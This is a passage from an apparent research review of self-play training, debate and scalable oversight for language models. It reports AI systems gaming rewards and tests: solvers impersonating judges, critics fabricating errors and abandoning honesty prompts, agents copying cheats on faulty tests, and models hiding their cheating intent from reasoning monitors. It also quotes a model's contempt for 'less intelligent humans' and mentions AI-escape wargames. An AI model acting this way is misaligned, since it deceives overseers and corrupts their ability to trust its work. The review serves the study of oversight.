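The solvers failed in two ways. Those rewarded for agreement soon gave the same answer on every attempt, right or wrong. They could agree most easily on ambiguous programs, so bad tasks earned them more reward than good ones. Solvers rewarded for true outputs failed because the proposer filled the training pool with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, which made the rewards meaningless. That can't happen in the tiny language, where these solvers stayed close to their starting accuracy. Solvers rewarded for agreement got worse there too, so ambiguous programs can't be the only reason they failed.

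Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the proposer was better informed. Pu and colleagues think this is because a proposer judged by true outputs writes clean, well-structured programs, and the solver quickly settles on one answer for them. The solver's reward does not depend on whether that answer is correct. The evidence is thin, since it comes from comparing two Python runs, and in the tiny language the run with the better-informed proposer ended with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

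Pu and colleagues ran an experiment in which both roles judged themselves and the gate let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected. On the training tasks, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. When the gate let through 20%, test accuracy was still 0.651, but at 40% it was 0.004. Even at 40%, a broader average that included other coding tasks was slightly above its starting level, so a team that watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

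The gate admits a program only after Python has executed it, so the training run in which both roles judged themselves still had an outside check. Python ensured that every question had an answer, although it never graded any answers in that run. A gate like this would be hard to build for questions about history or medicine, which can't be executed as code.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable, which seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that self-grading eventually fails. Run length may explain some of the difference, since Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable run lasted about 1,000. He and colleagues also took their maths problems from an existing dataset with known answers, so the problems had already passed something like a gate, yet training still collapsed. A good gate probably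 removes one cause of failure and delays another. It also lets in fewer tasks as training goes on. By the end of the run with the strict gate, less than 1% of the proposer's output entered the pool, and progress had stalled.

### Adding outside information

Documents can supply some of the information that a closed self-play system lacks. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPICE* that ordinary self-play stalls because factual mistakes build up and because the proposer knows nothing that the solver doesn't. In their system, the proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer comes from it. The solver answers without seeing the passage. The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's attempts are correct. With eight attempts, the reward is 1 for four correct answers, 0.82 for two and 0.04 for none.

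| Starting model | Before | After training with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 35.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 43.0 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 14.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 20.5 | 32.4 |

These are averages over maths and general reasoning tests. The method beat R-Zero and Absolute Zero on all four models. To check that both roles were improving, the researchers tested later versions of each against an early version of the other. The early solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% as the proposer's questions got harder, while later solvers' success rate on the early proposer's questions rose from 55% to 85%.

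No person writes the questions, but people wrote most of what the documents contain. The answer key will be wrong if the document is wrong, and the proposer can also misread a passage. Documents therefore help a model learn what people have already written down more than they help it with questions that nobody has answered.

A small amount of human data may also keep training from going wrong. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) introduces R-Few, which gives the proposer a few human examples and trains the solver on tasks of suitable difficulty. With 1–5% of the usual human data, R-Few approached or beat systems that used far more. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a tool that checks answers during the vote and can overturn a popular wrong answer before training rewards it.

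Some tasks are easy enough for a model to check its own answers. He and colleagues tested this on a puzzle called Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They used a separate prompt to have the same model judge whether its solution was correct, and its verdict became the reward. After about 200 steps, the verdicts became less reliable as the solver exploited their mistakes. Their reliability then recovered, and the share of puzzles solved kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions went from solving just over 60% of the puzzles to more than 80%. According to He and colleagues, DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* also uses self-verification results as rewards, but implements the idea differently.

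He and colleagues count this as an external reward because it relies on checking being easier than solving (the generation-verification gap), but the model still does the checking. Its judgement of an arithmetic puzzle can recover because each solution is short and has a definite answer, which may not be true of a long argument or a business plan.

### Labels that fit together

The best evidence that self-grading can beat human grading comes from Anthropic. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues had a pretrained model label a set of examples by searching for labels that fit together. They aimed to bring out concepts, such as truthfulness, that the model had already learned from human text.

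The method gives each set of labels, $D$, a score:

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D).$$

$P(D)$ is high if the model can predict each label after seeing all the others, $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. For instance, marking both 5 + 5 = 8 and 5 + 5 = 10 as correct is a contradiction. A search starts with a few random labels, adds more one at a time, and mostly keeps changes that raise the score. The model then trains on the result. Unlike voting, this method requires a label to fit with those on other questions, so a confident mistake isn't accepted just because the model repeats it.

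On tests of truthfulness and school maths, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones. On judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, it worked better than training on labels from crowd workers. Wen and colleagues also tested the method on guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, a task models do much better than people. It reached 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators.

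They then used the method to train a reward model for a chatbot. It scored 75.0% on a standard test, while one trained on Anthropic's high-quality human labels scored 72.2%. A chatbot trained against the self-labelled reward model won 60% of comparisons with one trained against the human-labelled version. Another of Anthropic's reward models decided these comparisons, so they don't establish that people would prefer the first chatbot. Both chatbots were much weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had trained for longer on more data.

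The method can only find concepts that stand out to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance, since nothing in the examples would lead a model to that preference. They say people would still have to specify what they want and check that the model has understood it.

The model may also find the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods of this kind on maths questions with misleading features added. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the added feature was sycophancy, compared with less than 5 when it was based on punctuation. Labels based on what a user wants to hear can be just as consistent with each other as labels based on what is true. The researchers could tell which concept the model had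 found because they had the correct answers. On questions that no person can answer, researchers could not tell this from the labels' consistency.

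## Experiments in which models argue before a weaker judge

Self-grading fails largely because a model can't recognise some of its own mistakes. In debate, another copy of the model is rewarded for pointing them out, and a weaker judge decides who is right. These experiments are the closest test of self-play as oversight, since a stronger model learns from a weaker one's verdicts. Theorems about debate assume players far more capable than any real model, so only experiments can show whether training to win debates also makes a model more accurate. Researchers usually use questions with known answers and hide the answers from the judge.

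### Debates about a story the judge can't read

The early evidence was mixed. Short debates between people didn't help human judges, and a 2023 attempt to train language models as debaters didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first clear gain from training.

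The debates were about multiple-choice questions on short stories. Both debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Both debaters gave their opening speeches at the same time, read each other's, and then gave a second speech. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts.

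During training, the model wrote two versions of each of its speeches. The researchers continued the debate from each version to the end, and the version's reward was the judge's final confidence in the model's side. The model then learned to prefer the version with the higher reward. By the end of training, it won 67% of debates against an average version of itself from the same run, up from 31%. The judge also picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often, although the reward never depended on which answer was right.

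For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained a *consultant*, a model that argues for one assigned answer with no opponent. The consultant also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. They then varied how the judge saw the arguments, with these average results:

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A consultant arguing for one answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
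| A consultant for each answer, judged side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the difference between 68% and 77% came from giving the judge arguments for both answers. Letting the debaters reply to each other added at most 2 points, and the judge did just as well when each debater gave a single speech and could not reply. This result fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on one side refuting the other's lies.

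Training against an opponent seemed to improve the arguments. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had before training, whereas 98% of what the trained consultant quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. The debaters' tactics also worked about as well on a different judge, while the consultant's worked less reliably. But the debaters knew more than the judge only because they could read the story. A person overseeing a more capable system might have all the relevant documents and still not understand them.

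### Solutions that a smaller model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used an opponent for a different purpose, which was to make a model's solutions easier for people to check. Working at OpenAI, they had one large model solve school maths problems in two roles. As the *helpful prover*, it earned rewards for right solutions that convinced a smaller model, the verifier. As the *sneaky prover*, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that did the same. Each round had two phases:

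1. The verifier trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from the starting model and from earlier provers.
2. The prover trained in both roles against the new verifier.

The prover's reward depended on how the verifier's score for a solution compared with the average for that problem and role. If the score was 0.4 above average, the helpful prover earned 0.4 for a right solution and lost 0.4 for a wrong one, and the sneaky prover's rewards were the reverse. Any solution that scored below average earned −1, so both provers had to convince the verifier to earn a positive reward.

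Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model only to get right answers. Its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and people who had 45 seconds to check each one became slower and less accurate as its training went on. After the prover-verifier game, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the starting model. The helpful prover was more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the one trained only for right answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

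In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes were subtler. People also missed more of them, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The game worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but training became unstable when it had only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and people found the solutions hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very like itself, but they can't rule out that badly chosen settings were the cause. If their suspicion is right, a copy of a model may be a poor choice of judge for that model.

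Both the verifier and the prover trained on the right answers. The game can therefore make solutions clearer where an answer key exists, but it doesn't show how to train a model without one.

### Training a solver and a critic together

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems without using the correct answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces human raters. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout training and could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge.

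A debate went like this:

1. The solver reasoned privately and then wrote a solution.
2. The critic, which was the same model with a different prompt, read the solution and wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right.
4. The solver earned the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic earned the rest.

The solver and the critic each earned their share of the eight votes, so if six went to the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is *constant-sum*. Subtracting a half from each reward would make it zero-sum without changing either player's best strategy.

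To work out which moves had helped, the researchers picked one turn of each debate at random, sampled several versions of it and played each one out to a verdict. About half the training therefore went into solving problems and half into criticising solutions. They used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in a separate run that trained the solver on them directly. The best accuracy on held-out problems was:

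| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training on true answers beat training on the judge's verdicts alone by 4.67 points, and adding a critic recovered 2.11 of them:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%.$$

A gain of 2 points is small, and the 45% is less precise than it looks because it depends on a single run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they say this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison combines four debate runs with somewhat different settings and three runs without a critic.

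### Why stability matters more than the peak

Accuracy levelled off near its peak when there was a critic, but without one it soon peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising.

On a task with no answer key, nobody can see when accuracy peaks. A team training without a critic would probably continue past the best version because the reward would still be rising. It could therefore get the 72.6% only if it could already measure accuracy, whereas a team using debate could get close to 74.7% without knowing when to stop. Kenton and colleagues consider this advantage more important than debate's higher peak.

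They tracked how well the judge was doing with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

$$\frac{R_a W_r - W_a R_r}{\sqrt{(R_a+W_a)(R_r+W_r)(R_a+R_r)(W_a+W_r)}}.$$

$R_a$ and $W_a$ are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and $R_r$ and $W_r$ are the numbers it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the wrong ones. The solver's average reward and the coefficient are then both 0.69. If the solver learns to be more persuasive without being right more often, the judge might accept 68 right solutions and 24 wrong ones. The average reward would rise to 0.92, while the coefficient would fall to 0.29. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

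Without a critic, the solver used crude tricks. It wrote comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated the solver's steps. With a critic, the solver didn't learn to impersonate anyone, although it still skipped steps and sometimes called a problem flawed.

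Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from true answers did. They suggest this is because a trick that fools the judge on one problem tends to fool it on others, whereas learning to solve one problem may not help much with the next. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the solver also began to exploit the judge sooner. Even a few exploitable tasks might therefore teach a model a trick it can use widely.

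Two simpler remedies without a critic both failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking. Requiring short, numbered steps lowered the peak and made the later decline worse.

To check whether the two sides were just cycling through tactics, the researchers played solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in the run. Both sides improved at first, then levelled off by about 40% of the way through the run, with no clear sign of cycling. Nobody knows why accuracy stopped short of the level reached with true answers.

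### An extra round for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then made the judge weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to under 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver exploited this judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped further. With both, accuracy nearly matched what the stronger judge had achieved with a critic alone. The reply made no difference with the stronger judge, which was already performing well.

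This is encouraging for oversight, since people may one day be in the weaker judge's position. But the debates were bad. The critic made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The solver replied in bold and capital letters and attacked the critic. The extra round still made the verdicts more accurate, and the judge focused more on the mathematics, but a person would have learned little from many of the arguments.

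### Critics that fool the judge

The critic also has an incentive to exploit the judge, because its reward is higher whenever the judge rejects a solution, right or wrong. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write on the team's blog that accuracy collapsed in these runs. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

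The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before choosing an objection, while the solver has to anticipate every objection. But a 150-word limit also restricts honest critics, because some subtle errors take longer to explain.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about dishonest critics, because they would keep only the solver's first answer when people use the model. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of judging individual answers. This seems reasonable as long as the critic's lies don't distort what the solver learns, but auditors would still need a way to detect when that happens.

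In a similar project by Wells and co-authors (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Both can happen at once because the solver learns from differences in reward. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones, and the critic's spurious objections lower these figures to 40% and 10%. Right solutions still earn 0.3 more than wrong ones on average, so the solver has the same incentive to be right. But the judge now rejects 60% of right solutions, so its verdicts would be a poor guide to which answers to trust. If the critic got the judge to reject every solution, the difference in reward would disappear and the solver would learn nothing.

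The set-ups differed in how much the model had left to learn. The Wells project used easier problems, and its model could already solve most of them and judge most solutions correctly. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the developers limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic that rarely finds a real error has little to gain from looking harder, so persuasion may have been an easier way to increase its reward. The DeepMind model still had a lot to learn about both solving and criticising. This explanation is plausible, but the projects also used different models, judges and training methods, and nobody has varied the difficulty of the problems alone.

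Debate can also fail when training follows the theory closely. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate, in which one side splits a claim into parts and the other assigns probabilities to them. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but the incentives still broke down in practice.

### When the prompt and the reward disagree

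Kenton and colleagues also tested a solver that they told to give a wrong final answer. At first it often did, and it sometimes revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." Its accuracy started much lower than a normally prompted solver's, but training raised it to a similar peak and made the two solvers' behaviour indistinguishable, apparently because ignoring the instruction was the easiest way to win.

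This happened with and without a critic, so the judge's reward was enough to override the instruction. Debate again gave a higher peak and more stable verdicts. But a prompt is easy to override, and the researchers call this a relatively mild test. They didn't test a model that had learned to mislead during earlier training, which would be much closer to the case people worry about.

The reward also overrode instructions to be honest. The researchers usually prompted the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic prompted to argue against the solution. When the researchers prompted the critic to mislead a weak judge, training didn't correct this behavior. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them, though the solver's accuracy still improved.

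### Whether the critic has to learn

If a fixed critic worked as well as one that trains alongside the solver, debate would be simpler and use less compute, and the critic would have fewer chances to learn tricks. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested whether it does in 2026 by selecting among a model's outputs instead of training the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pairing of a solution with one of its critiques. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver and the critic each submitted the best of several random samples.

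If $N$ solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance that the best of $n$ random draws is the one at rank $k$ is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions, ten draws include the top-scoring one 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. Increasing the number of draws, $n$, therefore gives a rough idea of what training to please the judge would do.

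On programming problems, choosing solutions that the judge liked lowered their accuracy. Adding a critique, with or without a reply, reversed this. But choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on programming problems, Lean proofs or visual puzzles. Replies improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs.

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind found the opposite in early runs. Debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without one, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. Selecting among a model's answers can only find tricks the model already uses fairly often, whereas training can develop a trick over thousands of steps and apply it to every problem. A fixed critic might cope with the solver's existing mistakes but not with new ones. Arcadia's main tests also covered only 28 problems,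 gave the debaters no private reasoning and couldn't detect small effects. The DeepMind result is probably better evidence about training, but it comes from preliminary experiments that the paper describes only briefly.

### When a critique helps

Before using debate to train a model, developers could check whether it improves the judge's verdicts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) with five pairs of models, without training any of them. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The critic was free to agree, so no model had to defend an answer it considered false. For comparison, the solver also argued for its answer without a critic.

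The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often the judge checked the solution for itself, among a sample of its correct verdicts:

| Solver and critic | Judge | Change in score (points) | Checked without a critic | Checked with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
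| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the gain for the largest Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This improvement is useful for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for bad reasoning.

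Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. Both conditions failed in the same pairs, so the experiment can't show whether each matters separately. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

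They recommend testing for both conditions before using debate. Developers could run these tests on maths or code, but comparing the critic with the judge requires knowing the right answers, which people lack for the tasks where they most want to use debate.

A second speech from each side made no measurable difference, much as in the experiment with short stories. Most of the benefit seems to come from one independent critique, at least for judging finished solutions. Replies may still help during training, as they did with DeepMind's weakened judge.

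### Human and model judges

These experiments used models as judges, partly because people are too slow to judge millions of debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared human and model judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as whether "mirror life" raises safety concerns. In the human experiments, the researchers arranged for about half of the 507 participants to begin with a false belief about the general topic, and asked participants for their answers before and after the debate.

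| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. When people heard from a single consultant instead, their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

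The paper's title suggests a sharper contrast than these figures show. Each question had two possible answers, so people went from below chance to a little above it. Most of the large models were already right about 85% of the time or more, so they had less room to improve. When the researchers used prompts to give the models false beliefs, the models often stuck to them after the debate, but obeying a prompt isn't the same as holding a belief. The fall in Gemma's accuracy is harder to explain away, and it suggests that a small model can become less accurate after a strong model argues for a false answer.

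People who were confident after a debate were right more often. When the researchers kept only verdicts with at least 85% confidence, accuracy rose from about 61% to 75%, but they discarded almost three quarters of the verdicts. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not raise accuracy further. Groups of three identical model judges did worse when they had to reach agreement. Most of the drop came from groups in which two of the three judges had been given the true belief. The accuracy of those groups fell from about 93% to 82%.

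Training on human verdicts would therefore be possible but noisy. A model can learn from a reward that is right 58% of the time if it sees many examples and the errors are random. But if people consistently fall for the same arguments, training on more verdicts would just teach the model to use those arguments. Nobody trained the debaters in this experiment, so it doesn't show how human judges would cope with a model that had practised on them.

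### As the gap in strength grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight gets harder as the overseen system becomes more capable. They had many language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent, and measured how often each model won against each of the others. They then gave every model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer should win with probability

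$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Finally, they plotted these ratings against the models' general ability and fitted lines to them. They measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The last column of the table gives an estimate from the fitted lines for overseeing a model rated 400 points higher:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Measured pattern as models get more capable | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
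|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | Judges improve, debaters barely change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a role-play | Overseers improve, opponents barely change | 9.4% |

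The estimates assume *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in a game against an equally capable opponent, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in a single step would succeed half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each would succeed 76% of the time, for an overall chance of 58%. With four steps, the overall chance would fall to 52% because there would be more chances to fail. If the overseer started with no advantage, splitting the job into two steps would lower the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

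Debate's score of 51.7% is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. It is by far the highest score in the table, but guessing almost never wins the other games. The measured pattern is more encouraging, since more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. This held on three of the four sets of questions, though nobody had trained these debaters to win. DeepMind's runs without a word limit show how much the pattern can change.

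Engels and colleagues measured only single games between existing models. To get the nested estimates, they assumed that the fitted lines continue without levelling off and that failures at different steps are independent. The opponents were deceptive only because they were prompted to be. Most importantly, the researchers counted a model that loses to its overseer as safe to use as the next overseer. Catching a fault that a model hid in one program doesn't make the model trustworthy, and they didn't test any method of making it trustworthy.

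## Evidence on whether behaviour stays as intended

In one example from *Absolute Zero*, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to predict what a short program returns for the word "cookie". The program checks whether the word starts with "code", so the correct answer is "False". The model gave that answer despite muddled reasoning, in which it got the value of one variable wrong and decided that the check would briefly succeed. Zhao and colleagues present this as a sign that the model had learned to keep track of a program's state, but the model would have earned the same reward if its reasoning had been flawless.

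Write $c$ for the model's reasoning, $a$ for its final answer and $D$ for the training tasks. Training a policy $\pi$ on checked answers tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ (c,a)\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,a)\big].$$

The reward $r$ doesn't depend on $c$, and tasks outside $D$ don't appear at all. Two models that give the same answers on $D$ therefore get the same score, even if only one would cheat a customer. Self-play makes $D$ much bigger, but mostly by adding tasks of the same kind.

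### What the starting model brings

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which began self-play from random settings, language models have already learned from a huge amount of human text, and many have also been trained to be helpful and honest. There is no obvious reason why rewarding such a model for solving Python puzzles would make it start lying in conversation. Many training methods also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. So perhaps the reward doesn't need to cover good conduct, because the model already behaves well and training mostly preserves that behaviour.

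This is plausible, but training updates reinforce everything in a successful response, including any boast or shortcut. The effects roughly cancel out if boasts are equally common in good and bad responses, but boasts become more common if they tend to go with success. Whether a norm survives depends a lot on whether breaking it ever helps a response succeed. It did in DeepMind's debate experiments, where critics told to be honest gradually stopped conceding that correct solutions were correct.

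### The passage from Absolute Zero

The Llama model wrote its remark about outsmarting "less intelligent humans" at training step 132, while inventing a puzzle. Its instructions explain much of the passage. They called for a program that would take deep reasoning to work out, described the task as an I.Q. test for a "test subject", and listed difficulty among the criteria. The model had more or less been told to outsmart the reader, but it added the contempt for humans itself.

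The passage shows that such reasoning can occur during self-play, but not that self-play caused it. Zhao and colleagues call these passages occasional but don't count them or report how often the untrained model writes similar things when given the same prompt. A better test would give the trained and untrained models a few thousand of these prompts, compare how often each writes such passages, and check whether the trained model acts any differently on unrelated tasks.

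*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) cites the passage as an example of unsafe reasoning that self-play might amplify from round to round. It is a position paper and doesn't measure whether this happens.

### Programs that look right

There is better evidence on how a narrow reward affects a model's mistakes. The faults critics found in Wen and colleagues' experiments concerned the questions about stories. The programming experiment used a different reward, closer to those in self-play. The model earned it if its program passed the two easiest of the problem's tests, which numbered about 34 on average. This was meant to imitate human raters, who in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

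After the model's training, raters approved 47.9% of its wrong programs, up from 29.6%. They spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the increase. Wrong programs could now pass every test that a rater wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, so raters had to rely more on testing. Only ten students took part, but nine of them made more mistakes after the training.

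When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing all the tests, it became more accurate and its wrong programs misled people far less often. This suggests that the narrowness of the reward was the main cause. A self-play system that writes its own programming problems and tests could easily create the same incentive, because simple tests are easier to write.

The mistakes were also hard to detect from the model's internal activations. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes these activations as input, but it did little better than guessing. A similar method had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues add that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be misled in the same way as the raters.

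### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites several studies suggesting that reward hacking, in which a model exploits its grader, can spread from training to unrelated tasks. One is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). If this happens in self-play, a flaw in a checker could also lead the model to misbehave on tasks that the checker doesn't grade.

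Punishing models for cheating can teach them to hide it. Vaid describes work by Baker and co-authors (2025), who used a monitor to read a coding agent's reasoning and detect reward hacking. The monitor worked until they made its verdict part of the reward. Under strong optimisation, agents then kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. Mitrani Hadida and co-authors (2026) found that models can learn to hide their intent this way even when the penalty applies only to their final actions, and that this behaviour carries over to new tasks.

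It therefore seems safer to fix the tests than to punish signs of cheating. Similarly, training the model not to write passages like the one from *Absolute Zero* might remove the warning without changing whatever produced it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid's own experiments concern teams of AI agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions said not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report a problem that couldn't be completed as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Some agents could also see their teammates' programs, often with a label showing whether the system had accepted them. These results come from several of the 17 experiments:

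| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

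Many agents cheated before they had seen anyone else do it. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record and did not read the sentence. The sentence only described the grading, and the instructions still prohibited cheating.

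Agents may copy a teammate's cheat because they treat its acceptance as permission, and some of them gave this as their reason. The cheat may also show them how to pass a test they couldn't otherwise pass. Both explanations probably matter, since an "accepted" label greatly increased copying but many agents also copied rejected cheats. Models may also have learned this tendency from human norms, since people are more likely to break rules when they see others doing so.

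The cheating didn't always persist. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but none cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

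The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the set-up.

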